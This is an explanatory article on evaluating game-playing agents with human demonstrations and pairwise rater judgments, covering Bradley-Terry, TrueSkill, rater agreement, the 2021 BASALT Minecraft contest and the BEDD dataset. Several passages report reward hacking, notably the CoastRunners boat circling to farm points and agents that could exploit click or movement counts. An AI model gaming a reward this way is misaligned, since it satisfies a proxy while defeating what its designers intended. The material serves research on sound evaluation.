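# Human demonstrations and pairwise human judgments as evaluation data for agents

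## How people judge agents when a task has no score

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is a program that acts step by step in a game, a simulation or the physical world. Most tests of agents produce a score that another program can calculate, such as points won or distance covered. Some tasks have no such score. For example, people can easily see that a new house clashes with the rest of a village, but it is hard to write a formula for this. For these tasks, researchers collect two kinds of data from people. Some people do the task themselves while software records what they see and do, and the recordings are used as training material and as a standard of competent play. Other people, called raters, watch agents attempt the task and answer questions about them, usually which of two agents did better, and researchers use these answers in place of a score.

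### Why a reward can be hard to write

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries things, a piece of code called the reward function returns a number for what it did, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The result can only be as good as the code. For *BEDD*, a dataset of human play and human judgments, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) paid people to play Minecraft, a game of digging and building in a world of blocks. One task with no reward function was to "build a beautiful waterfall" and then find a spot for a scenic picture of it.

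Part of the waterfall task is easy to program. Code that can read the game's internal state can check whether water is falling from a place where the player emptied a bucket. It is harder to program a check for whether the result is "beautiful". A programmer might reward the height of the fall, or the share of the picture that water fills, and either would be a fair guess at what people like. But Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, their proposal for a contest built on the waterfall and three other Minecraft tasks, argued that a reward function acts as the single source of truth about right behaviour in every situation, when it is only evidence, possibly flawed, of what its designer wanted. An agent rewarded for height would pour its bucket off the tallest cliff it could find, even if the waterfall looked like a thin blue line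 in the picture.

The best-known real case comes from the racing game CoastRunners, where players earn points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progress towards the finish. OpenAI's researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) classed the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward, which rewards steps towards a goal to make the goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which strategy is best, as they did here. A person watching the video could have seen within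 a few seconds that the boat was not racing.

A high game score doesn't necessarily show that an agent learned anything from people, even if researchers hide the score during training and use it only for testing. Shah and colleagues point out that in many Atari games an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies, so an agent driven only by curiosity still ends up with high scores. In Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, another group reached about a third of expert performance with a constant reward, because the task mostly rewards staying upright. In open-ended worlds like Minecraft, an agent can infer much less about the goal from the environment alone, but someone has to judge the results.

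### Demonstrations, seeds and comparisons

An episode is one attempt at a task, from start to end. A demonstration is a recording of what a person saw and which actions they took during an episode. The Minecraft recordings alternate between pictures and actions, with twenty pairs for each second of play.

Behavioural cloning is the simplest use of such a list: train an agent to predict the action that the person took in each recorded situation. In symbols, training adjusts the agent so as to maximise the sum, over every recorded moment, of

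log P(the person's action | what the person saw)

The sum doesn't use a reward function, but it measures how well the agent predicts rather than how well it does the task. A minute of play holds 1,200 recorded moments, and the most important step, emptying the bucket, may take up only a handful of them. An agent could predict nearly all the walking and looking around and never make a waterfall. So demonstrations provide a way to train an agent without a score, but they don't settle how to test it without one.

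Researchers usually run two agents from the same seed, the number that fixes the generated world, so that both start in the same place with the same terrain. In a pairwise comparison, a rater watches videos of both agents and says which did the task better. Some designs also let the rater call a draw, and the draw rate is the share of comparisons that end this way.

Milani and colleagues raised two difficulties with showing raters one video and asking for a mark out of ten. It is unclear what mark an agent should get for completing part of the task, and how to keep that mark consistent with the marks other agents get. A rater who has just watched five agents walk into walls, for example, may be generous to a sixth that digs a trench. With two videos side by side, the rater can judge each attempt against the other. This argument is plausible, but Milani and colleagues ran no experiment to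 test it, and their summary table overstates it by indicating that single grading provides neither easy comparison nor estimates of uncertainty. Average marks can provide both if raters use the scale in roughly the same way. The main advantage of pairwise comparisons is that they do not require raters to share a scale.

Pairwise comparisons show which of two attempts was better, but not how good either was. If two agents are asked to make a waterfall and both wander off without touching the bucket, one can still win because it ended up somewhere prettier. An agent can even top a whole ranking while failing the task almost every time. A slight preference also counts the same as a strong one. Researchers can partly address these problems by adding human players to the pool, which gives the ranking a familiar standard, or by asking raters a factual question, such as whether a waterfall exists.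 In *RoboArena*, a system for comparing robots (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators gave each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100 in addition to stating a preference.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A pile of comparisons is not yet a ranking. Different agents have met different opponents, and the better agent does not always win. The usual way through is to suppose that each agent has a hidden strength and to look for the strengths that best explain the results. In the Bradley-Terry model every agent has a positive strength, and if those of agents A and B are a and b, then

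P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

With strengths of 3 and 1, A wins three comparisons in four. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference:

log [ P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) ] = log a − log b

The odds therefore multiply along a chain. If the odds that A beats B are 3 to 1 and the odds that B beats C are 2 to 1, A should beat C at odds of 6 to 1, or about 86 percent of the time, even if no rater ever compared A and C directly. This lets a modest number of comparisons rank a large pool of agents.

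Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show that the model's strengths are unique only up to a common factor, or an added constant on the logarithmic scale. Strengths of 300 and 100, for example, give the same prediction as 3 and 1. Doubling the strength of every agent in the pool would not change the outcome of any comparison, so the comparisons cannot measure the agents' absolute level. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) makes the strengths unique by requiring them to sum to one, but this adds no information about the agents.

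Hamilton and colleagues trace the model to Ernst Zermelo, who devised it for chess in 1928; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Statisticians commonly fit it by maximum likelihood, choosing the strengths under which the observed results are most probable. The estimates are finite only if, for every way of splitting the pool into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. If human players win every comparison against programs, the pool fails this condition, and the data show that people are better but put no upper limit on how much better.

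For a fixed schedule of comparisons, the model's estimates depend only on how many each agent won. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because each pair of videos brings out a different merit. Each agent has one win, so the model rates all three equally, as it would if every preference were reversed. The standard model also doesn't allow draws, though statisticians have built extensions that do. It assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions, an assumption Atreya and colleagues set out to relax for robots.

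Shah and colleagues suggested that contestants could test their methods cheaply on a task that did have a reward, using the same formula to simulate a person's choice between two attempts. The strength of an attempt with total reward R is exp(βR). The constant β sets how consistent the simulated rater is. At zero, the rater chooses at random, and at high values it nearly always chooses the attempt with more reward.

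### TrueSkill and Elo

The Minecraft contests used a different rating method, TrueSkill, which Microsoft built to match players of similar ability on its Xbox Live gaming service. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, describe each player's skill with a bell curve, and so with two numbers: a mean μ, which is the best estimate of the skill, and a standard deviation σ, which is the uncertainty about it. A player's performance in any one game also varies around the skill, with a standard deviation β, the performance noise. The player with the higher performance wins. If the two skills were known to be s₁ and s₂, the chance that the first player wins would be

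P(1 beats 2) = Φ( (s₁ − s₂) / (√2 β) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Apart from the shape of the curve this is very close to Bradley-Terry. Using Φ instead of the logistic curve gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually fit data about equally well. In tests of agents the performance noise has to absorb a good deal: the luck of the seed, the agent's own randomness and the taste of whichever rater happened to watch.

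Draws enter through a margin ε. When two performances differ by no more than ε, the game counts as a draw. Herbrich and colleagues set the margin from the observed draw rate, so that for two equal players

draw rate = 2Φ( ε / (√2 β) ) − 1

With β at 4.17, a draw rate of 10 percent corresponds to a margin of about 0.74. With no margin, draws never happen, and the update after a game is short enough to do by hand. Write 1 for the winner and 2 for the loser, and φ for the height of the standard bell curve. First come four intermediate quantities:

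- c² = 2β² + σ₁² + σ₂², the total uncertainty about the result
- t = (μ₁ − μ₂) / c, the winner's lead before the game, measured against that uncertainty
- v = φ(t) / Φ(t), which is large when the result is a surprise
- w = v(v + t), which controls how much the uncertainty shrinks

Then the ratings change as follows:

- new μ₁ = μ₁ + (σ₁² / c) v
- new μ₂ = μ₂ − (σ₂² / c) v
- new σ² = σ² (1 − (σ² / c²) w), for each player with that player's own σ

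Two newcomers on the Xbox scale each start with a mean of 25, a deviation of 8.33 and performance noise of 4.17. Then c² is 2 × 17.4 + 69.4 + 69.4, or about 173.6, and c is about 13.2. Their means are equal, so t is 0, v is 0.399 / 0.5 ≈ 0.798, and w is v squared, about 0.637. The winner's mean rises by 69.4 / 13.2 × 0.798, or about 4.2 points, to 29.2, and the loser's falls to 20.8. For both players, σ² falls from 69.4 to about 51.8, which lowers the deviation to 7.2.

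After a single game, the two mean skills differ by more than eight points, but each still has a standard deviation of 7.2. If the skills were known to be exactly 29.2 and 20.8, the winner would have a 92 percent chance of winning a rematch. Accounting for the uncertainty, by using c in place of √2 β, lowers that chance to 76 percent. A second win would raise the favourite's mean by only 1.8 points, whereas a loss would move each player's mean by 5.7. Xbox Live displayed a deliberately cautious number, μ − 3σ, so that a lucky first game could not put anyone at the top of the table. That number is 0 for a newcomer and about 7.6 for the winner in this example.

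The older system that TrueSkill generalises is Elo, which Arpad Elo developed for chess in 1959. A player has one number, and after each game

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. In the common chess version the expected result is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), with d the player's lead in rating points, and this is Bradley-Terry in another notation: a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The constant K fixes the size of the steps. At K = 24, a win between equals moves 12 points from the loser to the winner. Graepel and Herbrich (2006) describe the resulting bind. A large K finds the right rating quickly and then lets single games keep throwing it about, while a small K gives a steady rating that may need more than 100 games to arrive.

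The more uncertain a player's rating is, the more TrueSkill changes it after a game. If a newcomer rated 25 with a standard deviation of 8.33 beats an established player rated 25 with a standard deviation of 2, the newcomer gains 5.3 points and the established player loses 0.3. In Elo, the winner must gain as many points as the loser loses. TrueSkill also handles teams and games with many players. Neither system uses the margin of victory.

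Milani and colleagues chose TrueSkill over Elo because it estimates uncertainty and can handle several agents in one comparison, but their raters compared two agents at a time, so only the uncertainty estimates mattered in practice. TrueSkill's gain in accuracy over Elo is also not always large. On one-on-one games from a test version of Halo 2, Herbrich and colleagues found that Elo predicted the wrong winner 33.2 percent of the time and TrueSkill 32.4 percent. The gap was much wider, 40.6 against 30.8 percent, when each system had to predict the games that the other rated as closest. TrueSkill processes games one after another and adds a little uncertainty between them because people improve with practice. A finished agent does not improve, and once all the comparisons have been collected, fitting them together, as in Bradley-Terry, gives a result that does not depend on their order.

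Either way, someone has to watch the videos, so the number of comparisons matters. Microsoft Research estimates that if the better player always won, ranking n players would take about n log₂ n two-player games. For 16 agents, that is 64 games, or eight per agent. In Microsoft's own experiments, the number needed was two to three times as high. Games between closely matched players give the most information because their outcomes are hardest to predict, so evaluators can save effort by sending raters those pairs.

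### When raters disagree

A rating method treats disagreement between raters as noise, so it is worth examining the disagreement before applying one. Raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer, can make them look much more consistent than they are. Suppose two raters each watch the same 100 attempts and answer whether the agent left the village unharmed.

| | Rater B: unharmed | Rater B: harmed |
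|---|---|---|
| Rater A: unharmed | 91 | 4 |
| Rater A: harmed | 4 | 1 |

They agree on 92 of the 100 attempts. Yet at least one of them reported harm in nine attempts, and they concurred on just one of those. Most of the agreement comes from the fact that both raters say "unharmed" 95 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement that two raters with these habits would reach by chance,

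κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here chance alone would give an agreement rate of 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If each rater had answered "harmed" half the time, the same 92 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

Raters comparing two videos tend to pick the left and right ones about equally often, as long as the researchers shuffle which agent appears on the left. If draws aren't allowed, chance agreement is then about 50 percent, so raw agreement of 75 percent gives a kappa of about 0.5. Kappa can be low even when raters are careful, because sensible people will split when two attempts are equally good.

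Cohen's kappa works for two raters. Fleiss's kappa covers larger groups, and the raters need not be the same people for every item as long as each item has the same number of them. Its observed agreement is the share of agreeing pairs of raters, averaged over the items: if four raters out of five pick the left video, six of the ten possible pairs agree. Its chance term comes from how often the whole group used each answer. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead,

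α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement to expect by chance. It tolerates missing answers, and it can weigh disagreements by size, so that marks of 4 and 5 count as closer than marks of 1 and 5. For the table above alpha also comes to about 0.16.

Agreement is how often different raters give the same answer about the same attempts. Reliability is how similar a score or ranking would be if someone repeated the whole evaluation. Validity is whether the score measures what its users think it measures.

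Raters who often disagree may still produce a stable ranking when there are enough of them, because individual quirks cancel in an average. Shah and colleagues relied on this when they planned their contest. They expected a second set of raters to return similar, though not identical, scores, given a calibration phase with example videos and enough comparisons. More comparisons do not make a ranking more valid, though. If every rater favors a poor waterfall because there is a pretty sunset behind it, the raters agree perfectly and a rerun gives the same ranking, but the ranking reflects the sunsets rather than the waterfalls. Shah and colleagues did not regard such bias as a major problem for a contest, where the entrants' job is to please the raters. For real applications, they held that someone would have to check that the raters' judgments match what is valuable.

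## The 2021 BASALT contest in Minecraft

The contest that Shah and colleagues proposed ran in the second half of 2021 at NeurIPS, a yearly machine learning conference. Its full name was the MineRL Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, or BASALT. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 300 people registered and ten teams submitted an agent for every task. Teams could use any method, including hand-written rules, as long as they did not read the game's internal state. The organisers' reason was that nobody can query the state of the real world that way either.

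### The four tasks

According to MineRL's *General Information*, the documentation for the contest software, an agent received a 64-by-64-pixel image and a list of the items it carried. It ended an attempt by throwing a snowball. Raters used the same written task descriptions as the entrants.

In **FindCave**, the agent starts on a grassy plain, searches for a natural cave and throws the snowball once inside. The organisers meant this to be the easiest task. A programmer with access to the surrounding blocks could test for stone overhead and little light, but an overhanging cliff or a hole the agent had dug might also pass that test. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) records that, for the next contest, the organisers explicitly stated that digging down from the surface was not allowed.

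**MakeWaterfall.** The agent starts in the mountains with two buckets of water, a pickaxe, a shovel and 20 blocks of cobblestone. According to the task page on AIcrowd, the website that hosted the contest, it must build a beautiful waterfall and then take a scenic picture of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent's view when it throws the snowball counts as the picture. A program can detect the water, but the raters also had to judge the picture's composition.

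In **CreateVillageAnimalPen**, the agent starts in a village, carrying fences, gates and food for luring animals. It must build a pen next to a house and get two animals of the same kind into it, without harming the village. Code could count the animals inside a closed fence, but harm is harder to define. AIcrowd's *CreateVillageAnimalPen* lists examples of harm, such as stealing animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms and attacking villagers, but also says entrants may need to reshape the ground. A rule against changing anything in the village would forbid this reshaping, and a list of forbidden acts would miss other harms, such as blocking somebody's front door with a fence.

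In BuildVillageHouse, the agent must build a new house in the style of the village and in an appropriate place, without doing harm, and then turn around slowly to show the walls and roof. The type of village varies, and AIcrowd's *BuildVillageHouse* gives a spot next to the village path as an example of a good location. A program that scored the new house by comparing it with its neighbours block by block would give the highest score to an exact copy. For 2022, the organisers asked for slight deviations that keep the style. They expected this task to be the hardest, and no team made much progress on it.

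### What the entrants received

The organisers supplied 40 to 80 human demonstrations per task. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) note in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* that not all of them complete the task. AIcrowd warned that some last longer than agents were allowed.

Entrants also got a baseline agent trained by behavioural cloning. On the waterfall task, where the recordings mostly show walking, it learned to go up to waterfalls but did not usually make one. It also had no memory, so it could not tell whether a waterfall it saw was natural or one it had made. Teams had up to four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback to train all four agents. Although the contest was meant to promote learning from human feedback, none of the top teams used the live feedback.

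### From pairs of videos to one number

For each match, the organisers chose two agents, one task and one seed, and showed videos of both agents to a hired rater, who said which had done the task better. The raters watched at normal resolution, although the agents had acted on a smaller version of the same picture. The organisers collected thousands of comparisons, stopping when the ranking looked reasonably stable. In their retrospective, Shah and colleagues thank eight people for this work, so each must have judged hundreds of pairs on average. They do not report how often the raters agreed with one another.

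Each agent received a separate TrueSkill score for each task, typically with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and the organisers then had to combine four scores into one. Their original plan was to subtract the average score of all entries on that task and divide by the standard deviation across entries, so that no single task would dominate. The trouble comes when all the agents do about equally well or badly. Suppose three agents wander around the village without building anything and end up with scores of 24.9, 25.0 and 25.1. The standard deviation is 0.1, so the formula turns their scores into −1, 0 and 1, exactly as it would if they had scored 20, 25 and 30. The organisers therefore put a floor under the denominator:

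combined-scale score = (x − mean) / max(deviation, 1)

With the floor, the three wanderers get −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The final score is the average over the four tasks. These are the results for the top four teams and the baseline:

| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | mina | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | 0.80 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.71 | −0.43 |
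| Pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.21 |

On the house task, the best and worst of the eleven entries scored only 0.30 points apart, less than half the typical uncertainty of a single score. Without the floor, these differences would have counted as much as those on any other task.

### How one waterfall won the contest

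KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task. Without that task, its average falls to about −0.05, while obsidian's rises to 0.74 and NotYourRL's to 0.69. KAIROS scored almost the same as the baseline on the cave and house tasks.

The floor also helped KAIROS. Across all eleven entries, the published scores have a standard deviation of about 1.00 on the waterfall, 0.75 on the pen, 0.55 on the cave and 0.09 on the house. The floor must therefore have applied to every task except the waterfall, so tasks on which the entries differed more carried more weight. Under the original formula, which divided the scores on each task by their own standard deviation, obsidian would have won with about 1.28, ahead of NotYourRL with 0.85, mina with 0.65 and KAIROS with 0.48. Some of this change in ranking is noise from the house task, but leaving that task out only moves KAIROS up to third. The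 choice of formula therefore decided who won. Neither formula is obviously right, though the floor is a sensible guard against noise, and one superb waterfall may well deserve more credit than a small lead on three tasks.

The margins were also small compared with the uncertainty. If each task score has a standard deviation of 0.7 and the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 0.35 for a team's four-task average and about 0.5 for the difference between two teams' averages. KAIROS led obsidian by 0.06. Shah and colleagues accept that a second evaluation could plausibly reorder the top three. Third and fourth place were 0.50 apart, only about one standard deviation by the same rough calculation, though Shah and colleagues call the gap between the top three and the rest large.

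The KAIROS team produced the waterfall mostly through engineering. They labelled 81,888 images from the demonstrations with tags such as "at the top of a mountain" or "animals in view", and trained a classifier to recognise these situations. A hand-written program used the classifier to decide what the agent should do next. The agent had learned from the demonstrations how to move around, but it followed a script to place the water, walk to the viewpoint and throw the snowball, so it did not matter that the recordings contain so few examples of a bucket being emptied. In a LessWrong discussion of the contest titled *BASALT*, one of the organisers had predicted that hand-written heuristics would not be enough unless a team put a great deal of effort into them. The best score on any task went to an agent that ran largely on such heuristics, although labelling almost 82,000 images arguably counts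 as a great deal of effort.

Goecks and colleagues ran a test of their own to find out which parts of the agent mattered. Seven raters made 268 comparisons between four kinds of video: the baseline clone, the full KAIROS agent, a version of it that wandered at random instead of using the learned navigation, and the human demonstrations. For each pair the raters said which had done the task best, which was fastest and which looked more human. These are the TrueSkill scores for doing the task best, averaged over the four tasks:

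| Kind of video | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 20.3 | 1.8 |
| KAIROS with random wandering | 24.2 | 1.5 |
| Full KAIROS agent | 25.5 | 1.4 |
| Human demonstrations | 32.6 | 1.9 |

Most of the improvement over cloning came from the scripts and the classifier. Learning to navigate from demonstrations added another 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error. On the waterfall task alone, the full agent scored higher than the human recordings, 26.5 to 24.4. This isn't strong evidence that the agent builds better waterfalls than people do, because the gap is again about one standard deviation, the human players were not guaranteed to finish the task, and the test drew videos at random instead of matching them by seed.

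### NotYourRL's reward model

The third-placed team, NotYourRL, tried something closer to what the organisers had hoped for. It set out to train a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of short clips to give higher numbers to the clips they prefer. An agent can then use those numbers as its missing reward. The team ran short of time, however, and generated the preferences automatically with three rules:

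- a clip of a human player beats a clip of an agent
- a clip of the trained agent beats a clip of an agent acting at random
- a clip from late in an episode beats one from early on

The reward model predicted these labels with over 80 percent accuracy on all four tasks. But training the agent on the model's rewards produced no visible improvement, so the team dropped that stage and submitted an agent trained only by imitation.

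The team suggested that the good and bad clips may have been easy to tell apart without conveying much about the task. For example, a network could recognise a human player from smooth camera movements without learning what a pen is. The 80 percent measured how well the model reproduced the three rules, and nobody had checked whether those rules identified good work. The team expected that real human comparisons would have helped but did not test this. It seems likely, since a person would at least look for the animals.

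### Draws, votes and time

Writing about the 2022 contest, Milani and colleagues put the 2021 draw rate at 80 percent. They cite the 2021 retrospective, but the figure does not appear there. A draw suggests that two agents performed similarly. In 2021, it probably meant that both had failed more often than that both had succeeded, since even on the cave task the best agents succeeded far less often than people do. The draw rate was much lower in 2022, though the organisers had also changed how they recruited raters.

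The public leaderboard was less successful. In their proposal, Shah and colleagues had estimated that human evaluation would cost about $100 per submission, too much to pay throughout the contest. Until the deadline, the ranking therefore relied on votes from website visitors and entrants, who were encouraged to vote by a lottery with $500 in prizes. Paid raters did the final evaluation, partly because entrants might have tried to sabotage their rivals.

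Too few people voted on the public leaderboard, and the final ranking was completely different from it. This did more damage than it would have in a contest with a reward function, where teams can check for themselves whether a change made their agent better. BASALT teams had to watch their own videos or trust the leaderboard. Shah and colleagues suspect that this was one reason BASALT attracted only 271 submissions, against 1,190 for MineRL Diamond, a sister contest with a reward function. They advised future organisers to make the public ranking accurate or remove it.

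The final evaluation also took longer than planned. The proposal set aside two weeks for the comparisons and two for checking the winners' code, with results expected by mid-November. The organisers did not finish until about a week before the December workshop, even though they received fewer submissions than expected and the top agents were easy to retrain. Some of the delay came from building new evaluation software, which a later contest could reuse, but they still recommended leaving at least three months between the submission deadline and the workshop.

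## The BASALT collection of human Minecraft demonstrations

Entrants in the 2021 contest had 40 to 80 recordings per task to learn from. For the 2022 contest, OpenAI paid for a far larger set, with 778 episodes of building houses and 5,466 of searching for caves. Milani and colleagues published it in 2023 as one half of BEDD, whose other half contains raters' comparisons of agents.

Twenty times a second, the recording software saved a 640-by-360-pixel picture of what the player saw, the keys the player was pressing and the movement of the mouse. The whole set contains about 26 million of these pairs of picture and action:

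| Task | Video files | Episodes | Hours | Size (GB) | Average episode (s) | Ended by the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 5,466 | 5,466 | 91 | 165 | 60 | 93% |
| Waterfall | 4,230 | 4,176 | 97 | 175 | 84 | 98% |
| Pen | 2,833 | 2,708 | 89 | 165 | 119 | 95% |
| House | 1,399 | 778 | 85 | 146 | 391 | 92% |
| Total | 13,928 | 13,128 | 361 | 651 | 99 | 95% |

### Who played, and on what instructions

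OpenAI had found the players through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and they had already recorded Minecraft gameplay for its earlier projects. The job advert did not require experience with the game, but people without any did not stay. Between April and July 2022, twenty of these contractors recorded the BASALT tasks for $20 an hour. Three members of the BASALT team also added recordings.

The budget for the contractors was $10,000, enough for 500 hours. If all of it was spent on these recordings, the collection cost about $28 per hour of released play, or 76 cents per episode. These figures exclude staff time and the recording software, which OpenAI had already built.

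The contractors read nearly the same task descriptions as the contest's entrants and could watch an example recording of each task. They had three minutes to find a cave, five to make a waterfall or an animal pen, and twelve to build a house. They finished by choosing to save and quit from the main menu, which replaced the 2021 method of throwing a snowball.

OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), which documents its Minecraft models and recordings, reports that the software also disabled the options screen so that players could not change the brightness. Milani and colleagues contrast their set with MineDojo, a much larger collection of Minecraft videos from the internet, many of which have streamers' overlays or altered textures. Fixed settings and written tasks make it reasonable to compare players' times. However, the times come from people who were paid to play Minecraft and may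 not represent newcomers, who could easily spend a minute working out how to place a fence gate.

### 361 hours or 600

In their retrospective on the 2022 contest, Milani and colleagues report over 600 hours of demonstrations. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), a thesis that discusses the contest, repeats the figure. It is almost certainly wrong for the released files. At 20 pairs a second, 361 hours makes 26.0 million pairs, as BEDD reports, whereas 600 hours would make 43.2 million. The file sizes also fit the lower figure. Most of the videos take up roughly 4 megabits per second. At that rate, 361 hours would take up about 650 GB, and 600 hours more than a terabyte.

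The error may have come from confusing hours with gigabytes, since OpenAI describes the set as around 150 GB per task, or 600 GB in all, but this is a guess. The larger figure might also have included recordings left out of the release, although the contractors' budget would not have covered 600 hours.

The number of episodes also varies between sources. *Incremental Hierarchical Tucker Decomposition* (2024), which used BASALT videos to test a data compression method, gives a total of about 20,000. BEDD's table gives 13,128, and its hours, episode counts and average lengths are consistent with each other.

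### What "95 percent success" counts

BEDD labels the last column of its table "success" and counts an episode as a success if the player ended it by hand instead of dying or running out of time. The 95 percent is therefore the share of episodes that players chose to end.

This is fairly good evidence for the cave task, because a player paid by the hour has little reason to quit before finding a cave. It is much weaker evidence for the house task. The label does not record whether the house matches the village, and a player might quit either because the house looks right or because it looks good enough to move on to the next episode.

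The label marks some failures as successes and some successes as failures. One cave episode counts as a success even though it ends in under two seconds, probably because of a misclick. In 67 others, whose file names suggest they all came from one player, the player finds a cave but then leaves it to look for more. These count as failures and make up about a sixth of the roughly 380 failures on the cave task. Reclassifying them would raise the task's success rate from 93 to about 94 percent. A few players also finished a waterfall and then stood looking at it until time ran out.

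Nobody checked the whole collection for task completion. The BASALT team looked for odd episodes by sorting the recordings on various measures and watching the extremes, and estimated that such episodes make up less than 1 percent of the total. This method will catch a two-second cave search, but it would probably miss a sandstone house in a village of spruce cabins if the player spent the usual six minutes and placed the usual number of blocks. The share of episodes that fail the task could therefore be much higher than the estimate.

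A random sample would give a better answer with little effort. Watching 100 house episodes would take about eleven hours and give an estimate within about ten percentage points of the true success rate, even in the worst case. Deciding what counts as the right style would be harder, and more than one person would have to judge each house to see how much they agreed.

### Faults in the files

The recording software split each recording into files of at most five minutes. Cave episodes were too short for this to matter, but the 778 house episodes fill 1,399 files. Treating each file as a complete episode would make the average house episode 3.6 minutes long instead of 6.5. It would also give an agent trained on the files many episodes that start with a half-built house.

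Putting the pieces back together is harder than it sounds, because different episodes can share an identifier and the escape key closes the inventory as well as ending play. The BASALT team joined two files when three conditions held:

- their identifiers matched
- the first file was exactly five minutes long
- the player had not pressed escape in the first file except to close a menu

The team checked the first frame of every video in the resulting split and estimated this rule's error rate at under 1 percent. The recordings come with a list of episodes that notes how each one ended.

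Some videos do not match their action files. One cave video runs past the three-minute limit, but its action file covers only 20 seconds. OpenAI warns that network errors during uploading also left gaps in some of its contractors' recordings. Removing all very short episodes would discard some valid demonstrations, since one player found a cave and quit in under three seconds.

The videos also differ in how the players' computers compressed them. About 88 percent use one version of the H.264 format and most of the rest use another. A neural network might detect this difference even though people cannot see it. This could be a particular problem when training a model to distinguish human play from agents' play, or good attempts from bad ones. If the two groups of videos were compressed by different software, the model could score well by detecting the compression without learning anything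 about waterfalls. NotYourRL's reward model may have used a similar shortcut in 2021.

### Time, movement and clicks

Milani and colleagues use average episode length as a rough measure of difficulty, which makes the house the hardest task and the cave the easiest. The ordering is plausible, but length also reflects how much work a task involves. Laying a wall block by block takes a while even for someone who finds it easy. Finding a cave takes a minute on average, yet a smaller share of players ended that task by hand than ended the pen task, perhaps because some started far from any cave.

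Evaluators can still compare agents with the human average. An agent that quits the house task after 20 seconds has almost certainly not built a house. Matching the average is at best weak evidence of success, though, because an agent that quits after six and a half minutes may have spent the time walking in circles.

The recordings provide two other proxies. The number of steps during which the player held down a movement key stands in for distance travelled, and the number of right clicks stands in for blocks placed. Players made around 180 right clicks per episode on the house task and between 20 and 40 on the waterfall and pen tasks.

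Neither proxy is exact. An agent that holds the forward key against a wall gets the same movement count as one that runs across a plain. The right mouse button also opens chests and crafting tables and, on the waterfall task, empties the bucket. Movement counts varied most on the cave task, where the length of the search depends on the terrain. Milani and colleagues suggest that movement per step might work better there than total movement.

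These counts are most useful for identifying inactive agents. An agent that never moves is unlikely to find a cave, and one that places no blocks cannot have built a pen or a house. A program can check this from the agent's action log at almost no cost and as often as the developer likes, so an evaluator could remove idle agents before paying anyone to watch them. A high count is much weaker evidence of success, because an agent can place 180 blocks without making a house.

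Milani and colleagues recommend monitoring the proxies during training but warn against training an agent to maximise them, because they are easy to exploit. In human play, right clicks correlate with building because people click in order to build. An agent rewarded for clicking could instead collect its reward by opening and closing the same chest, much as the CoastRunners boat exploited its reward. Combining the proxies would not help much, because an agent could spend the right amount of time, walk the right distance and place the right number of blocks while leaving a trail of dirt across a field.

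Comparisons of pace also need care. In the example training code released with BEDD, Milani and colleagues remove the moments when the player did nothing, based on OpenAI's experience with its own models. An agent trained this way has seen no examples of a player pausing, so it may act faster than people without being better at the task.

Evaluators can also hold back some recordings and measure how well an agent predicts the actions in them, but this does not measure whether the agent succeeds at the task.

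### The demonstrators and the ranked experts

The human players in the 2022 ranking were two of BEDD's authors, not a sample of the people who made these recordings. Milani and colleagues recorded them separately, on the same seeds as the agents.

Both experts finished well ahead of every agent, but this does not show that a typical demonstration would. Most of the demonstrations came from other people, who played hundreds of episodes for an hourly wage and were not competing for a ranking. An evaluator who wants a human standard for new agents would do better to record players on the test seeds than to pick videos from the collection.

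### Training on the recordings

The teams in the 2022 contest used the recordings as training material in different ways. The winning team, GoUp, hand-labelled thousands of images from them to train programs that detect caves, animals and flat ground. UniTeam's agent searched the recordings for the moment most like its current situation and copied what the player had done next. It searched again when the two situations became too different, or after 128 steps. A third team, voggite, trained an agent by behavioural cloning but gave more weight to rare actions, such as emptying a bucket.

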